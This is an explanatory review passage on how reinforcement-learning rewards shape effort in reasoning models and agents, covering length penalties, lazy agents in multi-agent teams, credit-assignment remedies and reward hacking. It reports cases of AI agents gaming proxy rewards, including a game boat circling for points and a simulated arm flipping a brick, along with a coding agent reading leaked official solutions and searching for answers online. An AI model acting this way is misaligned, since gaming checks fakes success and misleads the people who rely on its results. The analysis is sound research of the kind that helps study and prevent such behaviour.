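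Li and colleagues trace the problem to adding the length score to the task reward, which lets a model raise its total reward by writing less without improving its answers. They tried several weights for an added penalty, and all of them hurt performance. Training collapsed with the Kimi reward, so they reported no scores for it.

Wang and colleagues tested the difference more directly. Their method gives credit for concise reasoning only when the answer is right. When they replaced this with a plain weighted sum, so that concise wrong answers also earned credit, the share of right answers on held-out questions fell by about a tenth. The model, data and measure of conciseness stayed the same, so this is good evidence that rewarding wrong answers for brevity lowers accuracy.

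A severe penalty for very long answers can have a similar effect. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of −1 to any answer that ran past the maximum length and 0 to a wrong answer within it. If three answers in a group of four run over and the fourth is wrong, the wrong answer scores 0.75 above the group average, so training reinforces it.

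### Repairs

Most fixes compare length only among correct answers. Peng and colleagues do this, then multiply the resulting penalty by the share of answers that were correct, which makes the penalty weaker on hard questions than on easy ones. Tan and colleagues recalculate any advantage with the wrong sign, so that all correct answers, and only those, have a positive advantage. They also give less weight to the part of a correct answer that comes after the model first reaches the solution.

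GR³ multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = old reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length of the group)

A wrong answer's reward of 0 stays at 0 however short the answer is, so the model can't get a reward just by being brief. The method also works when rewards fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as they often do when a second model grades the answers.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to score how concise an answer is, based on its length, repetition and irrelevant steps. The table compares three of these fixes with training without a length penalty.

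| Repair | Model and test | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, average of five tests | 39.3% (745) | 42.5% (597) |
| Peng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, average of four tests | 68.1% (6,061) | 68.5% (4,908) |
| Tan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% (9,913) | 52.7% (6,580) |
| Tan and colleagues | The same model, MATH500 | 93.4% (3,527) | 94.4% (2,318) |

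The repairs save a fifth to a third of the tokens with little or no loss of accuracy, a much better result than the simple penalties achieved. The gains in accuracy are less convincing. Much of the improvement Wang and colleagues report comes from a 40-question test on which the model got five more questions right, while its scores on two larger sets of mathematics problems fell slightly. The models are also small, and the tests are mostly mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A rule that penalizes only right answers is difficult to apply where nobody can easily check the answer.

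In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of its reasoning a model needs by cutting a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning short on MATH500 and making it answer at once. The model kept over 90% of its right answers with the first three-quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Some wrong answers also became right. Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little, which is fair for the last quarter of the reasoning but not for the last half, since the model lost about one right answer in four without it.

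They also found that the model almost never wrote a short answer by itself. Of 500 attempts at one problem, very few used under 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that it samples, so their training method cuts some answers short, adds a sentence telling the model to conclude, and rewards the shortest right answers most. On a set of olympiad problems, a smaller model trained this way wrote 46.3% less and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. Much of what these models write is surplus, so training one to write less doesn't have to make it less accurate.

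### Why models wrote less on the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a well-known experiment that seemed to show reasoning models giving up. The researchers gave the models four kinds of puzzle and could make each kind gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer without changing the rules.

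The experiment included OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy fell to zero. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were still well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the models often found the correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

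Critics objected to how Shojaee and colleagues measured failure. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. A model that had to list every move within 64,000 tokens would have fewer than two tokens per move, so it would fail however well it reasoned. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. The models were highly accurate and used under 5,000 tokens.

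This shows that the models knew the method, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out move by move. The *Comment* describes its test as preliminary. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that giving models the algorithm did not prevent the collapse.

Another objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat while following rules about who can be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of these puzzles had no solution. A model that stops early on an impossible puzzle wastes less effort than one that keeps going.

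The objections weaken the claim that models can't reason about large puzzles, but the drop in tokens remains. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models implicitly recognized they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. That would resemble the attempt-or-decline task, where the agent does best to decline when it will probably fail. But a token count can't show what a model recognized. A length reward that favours short wrong answers could produce the same drop by teaching the model to be brief on the kinds of questions it usually fails. GRPO's own length bias can't explain the drop because it has the opposite effect.

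An experimenter could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model, one with a length penalty on wrong answers and one without, and giving both the same puzzles. If only the penalized copy wrote less on the hardest puzzles, the penalty would be the likely cause. The models in the original experiment date from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current systems.

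### What 2026 models do at different effort settings

Some developers use length penalties to create a model's reasoning-effort setting. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 trained specialist models with different length penalties and then taught one model to imitate them. Kimi K3 was trained with a penalty for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Inkling was given an effort value during reinforcement learning, along with a penalty per token. Choosing low effort on models like these requests the behaviour that training produced when token use was heavily penalised.

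The study also measured the cost of the extra tokens used at high effort on tasks that a model solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to make changes to real software, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. The number of calls the agent made to the model roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case across all models and tests, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

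Some of the extra work went into checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on the same kind of task, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. Each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another test suggested that chance alone would produce about as many reversals. These results are a reason to doubt that the highest setting is always best, but they are not evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

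Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up answers more often at higher effort settings. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, agents could find the official solution in the software's stored history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the experimenters removed the history and restricted internet access, the agent still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, and its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. This is evidence against the idea that the agent takes this shortcut to think less, since that motive would be expected to produce more lookups at low effort. The pattern doesn't show that the agent prefers cheating, because an agent that takes more steps also has more chances to come across a solution.

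The study suggests starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the command-line tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered the cost by 17.4%. Part of that gain comes from having two attempts. The method also needs a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

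Low effort can also be enough without a second attempt. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran two versions of GPT-5.6 a total of 840 times on 14 routine office tasks, such as coding invoices and processing refunds. Each task included one item that the agent could not complete within the rules and had to set aside, but the agent also had a forbidden tool that would complete it. Xu and Wu report that the agents did the work correctly at both low and maximum effort and never used the forbidden tool. At low effort, the agents wrote about 43% fewer tokens and took 20% less time.

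The tasks were easy enough that the agent did them perfectly at both settings, so they could not reveal a small difference in quality. The evidence about temptation is also lopsided. There were only 30 runs in which the agent learned that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target while it could still use it on the blocked item, and 28 of those were at maximum effort. The results on ordinary work are more informative. At low effort, the smaller version did the whole job with a median of 72 reasoning tokens, compared with 408 at maximum, and it used tools 16 times at both settings.

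## Agents that leave the work to a teammate

An agent in a team can end up idle even when its reward includes no penalty for effort. In cooperative multi-agent RL, several agents act together and receive one shared reward for the team's result. Working out which agent earned the reward is called credit assignment. When credit is assigned badly, one agent may do nearly all the work while another does almost none.

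Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described a "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their account, one agent learns a useful policy first. When the other agent explores, it gets in the first agent's way and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages it from trying.

### How a shared reward teaches an agent to keep still

Suppose agents A and B fetch parcels through a narrow corridor, and the team earns one point per parcel. A already does this well.

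| What B does | A's parcels | B's parcels | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps still | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tries, unskilled | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tries, skilled | 9 | 7 | 16 |

If an unskilled B tries in half its trials, the average reward is 9. Keeping still has an advantage of +1 and trying has an advantage of −1, so training makes B try less often. Once B always keeps still, it gets no practice and never reaches the 16 points that a skilled pair would earn. The attempt-or-decline task had the same problem, but there the agent lost reward for its own effort. Here, trying lowers the reward because A delivers fewer parcels.

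Luck makes things worse for B. In a trial where the parcels lie close by, A might fetch 14 alone. If B gets in the way and cuts the total to 12, its actions still get an advantage of +3. Sunehag and colleagues call such signals spurious rewards, because they come from teammates' behaviour that the agent couldn't observe.

Their other example is a two-player football team that trains on the number of goals it scores. Once one player is the better scorer, the other's shots give worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. If the stronger player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker from 10%, each shot the weaker player takes instead of passing lowers the team's expected score by 0.2 goals, assuming the pass arrives. The weaker player may still run and pass throughout the match, so an agent can be "lazy" in this sense while staying active.

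### Why this is not free riding

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit and leaves others to bear the cost of producing it. This requires a cost that falls on the individual:

individual return = team reward − own cost of working

Suppose working deducts 7 points from a skilled B's reward but not from A's. B would get 16 − 7 = 9 for working and 10 for staying idle, so it would do best to stay idle, even though the team would lose 6 points. Without that deduction, a skilled B would get 16 for working and gain nothing by staying idle.

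An experimenter could distinguish a lazy agent from a free rider by giving the idle agent a competent policy and continuing training. A lazy agent as Sunehag and colleagues describe it should keep working, because the team now gets more reward when it does, while a free rider should go back to doing nothing.

Work on language-model teams often merges the two ideas. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists "free-riding / lazy agent" as a single failure, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. This definition describes the result, but the remedy depends on the cause. If working actually lowers B's return, better information about B's contribution won't make B work.

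### Splitting the team's value between agents

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy, value decomposition, uses Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the return an agent can expect after taking a particular action in a particular situation. Their method gives each agent its own Q-value and trains the sum to predict the team's return:

Q(team) = Q₁(what agent 1 has observed, its action) + Q₂(what agent 2 has observed, its action)

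After each step, the training program compares this sum with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts both agents' networks to reduce the difference. Each agent chooses the action with its own highest Q-value, and together these choices give the highest sum.

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains that the method assigns credit according to how well each agent's situation and action predict the team's return, without anyone labeling either agent's contribution. B's network can learn to value delivering if B's deliveries reliably precede a reward. It can also learn to avoid standing in A's path, if that reliably precedes a loss, without learning to avoid deliveries.

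Sunehag and colleagues compared the approaches on seven small two-player tasks, with ten runs of each. Value decomposition did much better than training the pair as one large agent or training each agent separately on the team reward. But in a fetching task with a single corridor, one agent could still end up lazy unless the two shared network weights. Sharing weights lets one agent use what the other has learned, which would remove the gap in skill that caused the problem in the parcel example.

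A sum also can't represent an action whose value depends on what the teammate does. Suppose two agents earn 5 points for hunting together, lose 6 if only one hunts, and get nothing if neither does. If each hunts a quarter of the time, hunting averages −3.25 points and staying out averages −1.5, so both agents learn to stay out, although hunting together would be best.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

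Another remedy rewards each agent for the difference it made:

difference reward = team reward − team reward without this agent

In the parcel example, B gets 10 − 10 = 0 for keeping still, 8 − 10 = −2 for clumsy attempts and 16 − 10 = 6 for skilled work. In the lucky trial, it gets 12 − 14 = −2 for clumsy attempts, so it no longer benefits from A's luck.

A related method, the counterfactual baseline, keeps the agent in the team but compares the value of its action with the average value of the actions it could have taken, with its teammates' actions unchanged. Both methods need the result of something that did not happen. With robots, this usually has to be estimated, because rerunning the moment means resetting the world. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that language-model teams are different because they work through a shared text, so a program can return to any message, replace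 it and rerun the rest.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested a simple version on a Thinker, which writes some reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the answer. They measured the Thinker's contribution by having the Solver also answer the same question alone. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 from 75.4% under a shared reward to 77.6%. On AMC23, which has only 40 questions, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. The evidence for an improvement is modest, because each figure comes from one run and the method used extra computation.

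Li and colleagues prove that if the subtracted reward does not depend on the agent's own actions, subtracting it leaves the average direction of training unchanged and can only make the signal less noisy. In the parcel example, an unskilled B that tries half the time averages −1 under the difference reward, so keeping still again has an advantage of +1 and trying has an advantage of −1. B learns faster whether it is helping, but while it is clumsy, the right thing for it to learn is still to keep out of the way. It also needs a way to practise, such as training alone first.

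Removing one agent at a time also gives odd results when agents duplicate each other. If A and B can each earn the full 10 points alone, and together they still earn 10, removing either changes nothing and both get zero. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, instead averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could form. For two agents,

A's credit = ½ × (reward with A alone − reward with nobody) + ½ × (reward with both − reward with B alone)

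This gives A and B 5 points each. The number of possible teams doubles with every extra agent, reaching 1,024 for ten agents, so exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies Shapley credit to teams of language models. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, the method samples some of the possible teams and combines the result with rewards for the overall task and for using tools.

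### Detecting which agents caused the reward

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, argue that agents become lazy because they can't tell whether they caused the reward. In one of their games, four agents hunt two moving prey, and it takes at least two agents at once to catch one. All four agents get +5 for each catch, even those that were nowhere near the prey.

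Their remedy gives each agent a factor cᵢ, which is 1 if the agent helped cause the reward and 0 if it did not. Training then moves the agent's Q-value towards

cᵢ × team reward + γ × value of the best next action

In the hunting game, an agent gets credit only if it could see prey just before the catch. This removes the reward from an agent in a far corner, but an agent that only watches from nearby still gets the full 5 points. The rule also relies on knowledge of the game, so Pina and colleagues tested an automatic method for finding causal links. They report that withholding credit improved the team's performance and the agents' individual abilities.

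*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) instead measures whether an agent's actions affect the state of the world outside the agents, and encourages agents to have such effects. This could make an idle agent act, though its effects may not be useful. Rewards for taking part can fail in a similar way. The survey of orchestration traces describes systems in which a coordinating agent earns a bonus for running several helpers at once and creates helpers that do no useful work. Kimi's developers countered this by adding a reward for finishing.

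The clearest numbers on causal credit come from a language-model team, in which the lazy agent and its busy teammate were the same network.

### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, an existing training method that uses one language model in two roles, with different instructions for each. A planning agent breaks a mathematics problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns until the planner ends the discussion and the reasoner gives the answer. Training rewards only the final answer and gives every turn the same advantage.

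After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing, or summarised or copied the planner's text. In one problem, the two agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, and calculated 2,520. The reasoner replied with a blank, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer instead of the correct 1,260. Two agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method got it right after the planner asked which letters repeated and the reasoner found both repeated letters.

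The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model from attending to one turn's text and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the turn had contributed little. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

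This is good evidence that the reasoner's text stopped mattering, but it doesn't measure effort. If the reasoner carefully checked the planner's calculation and repeated the correct result, blocking its text might change little, because the result would still be visible in the planner's turn.

The researchers compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter pair on MATH500.

| Version | MATH500 |
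|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

The test has 500 questions, so the drop after ReMA training is three correct answers, which could easily be chance. With the instructions, the system answered six more questions correctly, also a small difference. The instructions required the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner and barred the reasoner from replying with a blank, so the improvement may have come partly from giving the reasoner something to do.

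Averages over seven mathematics tests give a fuller picture.

| Model size | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | One agent trained alone | Zhang and colleagues' pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 42.6% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

Training with ReMA improved the pair at every size, but the pair still did worse than a single agent trained on its own.

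Zhang and colleagues' method makes three changes. It stops dividing each trial's contribution to training by its number of turns, gives credit for causal influence averaged over turns with similar meanings, and lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The score fell to 45.3% without the credit for influence, 47.9% with the division by turns restored, and 50.6% without restarts.

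So the credit for influence seems to help, although its published formula is puzzling. It takes the log-probability of the next turn with the earlier text hidden and subtracts the log-probability with that text visible. The result is negative when the text made the next turn more likely, so adding it to the advantage would penalize influential turns unless the code reverses the sign. The researchers also used extra examples to teach the model to restart beforehand, so the rise to 78.4% doesn't measure only the effect of reducing laziness.

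When the researchers added a score for each turn from a separate model that judges reasoning steps, the training run collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

### Does dividing by turns make agents lazy?

Zhang and colleagues blame the drift partly on how ReMA weights turns. If a discussion has T turns, each consisting of a message from the planner and a reply from the reasoner, its contribution to training is

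(1/T) × (contribution of turn 1 + … + contribution of turn T)

Suppose two discussions begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in 2 turns and the other in 6. Both have an advantage of +1, but each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short discussion and 1/6 in the long one. If the turns are otherwise comparable, training reinforces each choice in the short discussion three times as strongly. During the first 20 steps of training, discussions with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average, so the researchers argue that lazy replies received extra reinforcement.

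They also claim that the bias holds for failures, because the shorter of two failures "is penalized less", but their formula gives the opposite result. If both discussions fail with an advantage of −1, each turn gets −1/2 in the short one and −1/6 in the long one. The short failure is discouraged three times as strongly, just as dividing by tokens in GRPO discourages short wrong answers more. The ELLIPSE discussion was a two-turn failure, so the division would have made training discourage its blank reply more strongly.

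The two effects can cancel. Suppose short and long discussions of the same question both succeed half the time. Successes have an advantage of +1 and failures −1, so the short discussions' average contribution per turn is

½ × (+1/2) + ½ × (−1/2) = 0

The long discussions also average zero. On average, then, the division gives training no reason to prefer either.

Suppose short discussions succeed 60% of the time and long ones 40%, and the model chooses each equally often. Their average advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, so training favours the short ones even without the division. Dividing by turns changes these to +0.1 and about −0.03 per turn. If the success rates were swapped, training would favour the long discussions with or without the division. In a simple choice between the two, dividing by turns changes how strongly training favours one, but not which one.

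Zhang and colleagues' explanation therefore works only if short discussions succeed more often than long ones on the same questions. They show that lazy discussions were shorter, but not that those discussions succeeded more often. They do suggest that this might happen because the reasoner can be misled by its own earlier mistakes in longer exchanges. If real collaboration introduced enough errors, a planner that did everything itself would succeed more often, and training would favour blank replies. The mechanism would be much the same as in the parcel example, where a clumsy partner did less harm by keeping still.

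The olympiad result suggests that removing the division helps, but it doesn't show why. To test the explanation, an experimenter could train two otherwise identical pairs of agents, one with the division and one without, record the success rates of short and long discussions on each question, and check whether blank replies increase only when short discussions succeed more often.

### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

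The Thinker and Solver experiment, which included ReMA's shared reward, is the closest thing to an independent replication. Li and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the shared reward raised its MATH500 score from 74.4% to 75.4%. The score also rose with the three other models they tested, in one case from 46.4% to 78.0%. These results don't support the idea that a shared reward generally makes a pair worse than before training, though a pair can improve while one member contributes little.

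Li and colleagues also tested whether the Solver was using the Thinker's message by removing it after training. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.0%, or eight questions, with the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 61.0% to 56.4% with a smaller model. The Thinker was therefore contributing something, but these pairs had trained with the counterfactual reward. The researchers did not report the same test for pairs trained with the shared reward, nor did they count blank or copied replies, so the experiment does not show whether a shared reward would have made the Thinker lazy.

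## Game and robot agents that exploit a faulty reward

An agent can work hard and still fail at its task if its reward measures the wrong thing. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples, many from games and simulated robots. These older agents are useful for studying laziness because their rewards are simple, so one can usually see what earned the points and judge whether the exploit took less work than the task.

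### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare the proxy reward used in training with a true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. The two rewards are hackable if there is a change from some policy π to another policy π′ for which

proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but true return of π′ < true return of π

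Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching to the attic raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. It also means the robot cleans one fewer room, but the definition doesn't mention effort, and an exploit can take more work. In another of the paper's examples, the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3 points, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of just the kitchen raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5, so the robot exploits the proxy by cleaning an extra room.

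Whether a proxy that leaves something out is hackable can depend on whether the robot can act at random. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally and the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, no switch to another set can raise the proxy return and lower the true one. But if it can act at random, it can switch from cleaning only the kitchen, which has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, to cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.5 on both. This switch is a hack because it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

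Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same is true if the agent is limited to policies that do well on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, but a neural network that gives every action some probability isn't limited to a finite set.

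The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would give it nothing for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so what matters in practice is which exploits training finds.

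### Exploits that save work and exploits that don't

The simulated arm that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it was clearly doing less work. In the original experiment, described in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a reward of 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for stacking it. They blame the flip on a mistake in the lifting reward, which used the wrong reference point on the brick. They don't report what the flip scored. The arm could do the task, since their successful agents stacked the brick from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

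Another of their agents picked up the brick and held it instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The agent collected these rewards at every step. Suppose 100 steps remain and stacking takes 10 steps without reward. Holding the brick earns 25 points, a successful stack earns 90, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Trying to stack earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, so an agent that has just started learning to stack gets more reward by holding the brick. This is the attempt-or-decline trap again, but without a penalty for effort.

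A robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* also did less than its task required. It moved between the camera and an object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. The training method, from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), has no reward function written in advance. Instead, a person compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the agent learns to do what the person prefers. OpenAI reports no score for the trick, and dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

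The same training method also produced a more active exploit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point, even though keeping a rally going takes more play than ending it.

The best-known exploit that keeps an agent busy comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course rather than by making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.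 This exploit takes more work than the intended task, because the boat has to keep circling when it could have finished the race and stopped.

In the game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die at a precise moment so that they would repeat part of Level 1, where they earned more points than on Level 2. The paper gives no score for the exploit. Replaying a level is extra work within the game, but it lets the agent avoid the long period of low scores it would need to go through to master Level 2.

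People also tell a story about a line-following robot that drove back and forth over one stretch of line instead of following it, which would take about as much driving as the task. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested a similar trick in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using a boat race on a small grid. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. It can sail laps, as intended, or keep stepping off one arrow tile and back on. In a 100-step trial, stepping back and forth earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points, and Leike and colleagues say that sailing laps earns the same.

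Both trained agents learned to go back and forth. This exploit took as many steps as completing the task and earned no more reward, so neither saving steps nor scoring higher explains why the agents learned it.

### Why search finds the shortcut first

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. In the grid boat race, an agent moving at random steps off a tile and straight back on far more often than it completes a lap, so it gets many more chances to learn the exploit.

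Suppose a new agent hits on an exploit in 5% of its trials and on the intended solution in 0.1%. Both earn 1 point and everything else earns nothing. One training rule, called the natural policy gradient, adjusts for the way the network's parameters represent its choices. If the network can change the probability of each behaviour separately, the rule works out as

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × reward)

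where η is the size of the update and ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The exploit and the solution have the same reward, so each update multiplies them by the same factor and the exploit stays 50 times as common. The table shows what happens if each update doubles their probabilities relative to unrewarded behaviour.

| Updates | Exploit | Intended solution | Everything else |
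|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 62.0% | 1.2% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 2.0% | under 0.1% |

Once the unrewarded behaviour has disappeared, the exploit makes up 50/51 of all trials, or about 98%. This happens without any preference for ease. With no discount or step penalty, the result would be the same even if the exploit took ten times as many steps as the task.

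The ratio stays fixed only under some training rules. An ordinary policy gradient, with a separate parameter for each behaviour, changes common behaviours faster than rare ones, so the ratio would shift further towards the exploit. Chance can also favour the exploit. In a batch of 100 trials, the agent would find the exploit about five times, but nine batches out of ten would not contain the intended solution at all.

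Increasing the reward for the intended solution helps, but slowly. If that solution earned 1.2 points instead of 1, it would become more common than the exploit only after 29 updates. A designer who stopped training after 10 updates would still see the exploit in about 91% of trials.

Easy behaviour has an advantage in this process because random actions are more likely to produce it. An agent choosing among four moves at random has a 1 in 64 chance of producing a particular three-move sequence and a 1 in 4,096 chance for a particular six-move one. Flipping a brick is probably easier to do by accident than stacking it. An agent can therefore seem to prefer the easy way when it only found it first. A long exploit can also be easy to find if it earns reward along the way. The CoastRunners agent didn't have to discover its whole loop at once, because every target it hit earned points.

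Popov and colleagues' results support the idea that what an agent learns depends on what it happens to try. When they rewarded only a finished stack, their agents learned nothing, because random movements almost never stacked the brick. When they kept that reward but made success easier to reach by starting trials at points along a successful run, every agent learned the task. They didn't test whether this would also have stopped the brick-flipping. An experimenter could test that by keeping the faulty lifting reward, starting some trials near a finished stack, and seeing whether the agent still learned to flip the brick.

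### Model size, training time and finer control

If exploits depend on what training can find, more powerful agents might find more of them. Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments with nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards. They varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true return, and in four of those the drop was sudden. The table describes three of the five.

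| Task | Fault in the proxy | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | Measured average speed instead of commute time | Stopped the car before it merged |
| Setting epidemic restrictions | Ignored political cost | Tightened restrictions earlier |
| Giving insulin | Counted health risk but not the cost of treatment | Gave more insulin |

In the highway task, smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly, while larger networks kept it stopped on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the stopped car's passengers stranded. Pan and colleagues call sudden changes like this phase transitions, and a designer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of this one.

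Only the stopped car looks lazy. In the other two tasks, the larger networks intervened earlier or more heavily. A larger network seems to have made the agent better at raising the proxy return, whether that took more action or less.

Pan and colleagues also tested other ways of making an agent more capable, each in one environment. In Riverraid, a game about flying a plane over a river, they used a reward that put too little weight on smooth flying. Longer training improved both the proxy and true returns at first, but then the true return fell. In the traffic simulation, they varied how coarsely the car's acceleration was rounded. With finer control, the proxy return stayed about the same but the true return fell. In the epidemic simulation, they gave the agent better information through more testing for infection, which slightly lowered the true return without clearly changing the proxy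 return.

The proxy and true returns were positively correlated in most of the cases checked, even in agents whose true return had fallen. So a designer can't rule out reward hacking just because the two usually rise together.

The researchers designed the faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often hacking happens in practice. The insulin case seems closer to an incomplete instruction than to cheating. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and they count as failures only because the researchers defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money.

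Larger networks generally did better in another version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible and the true reward was the game score. They flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents, however, earned a high proxy return by exploiting a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. They did this even though they faced no penalty for effort.

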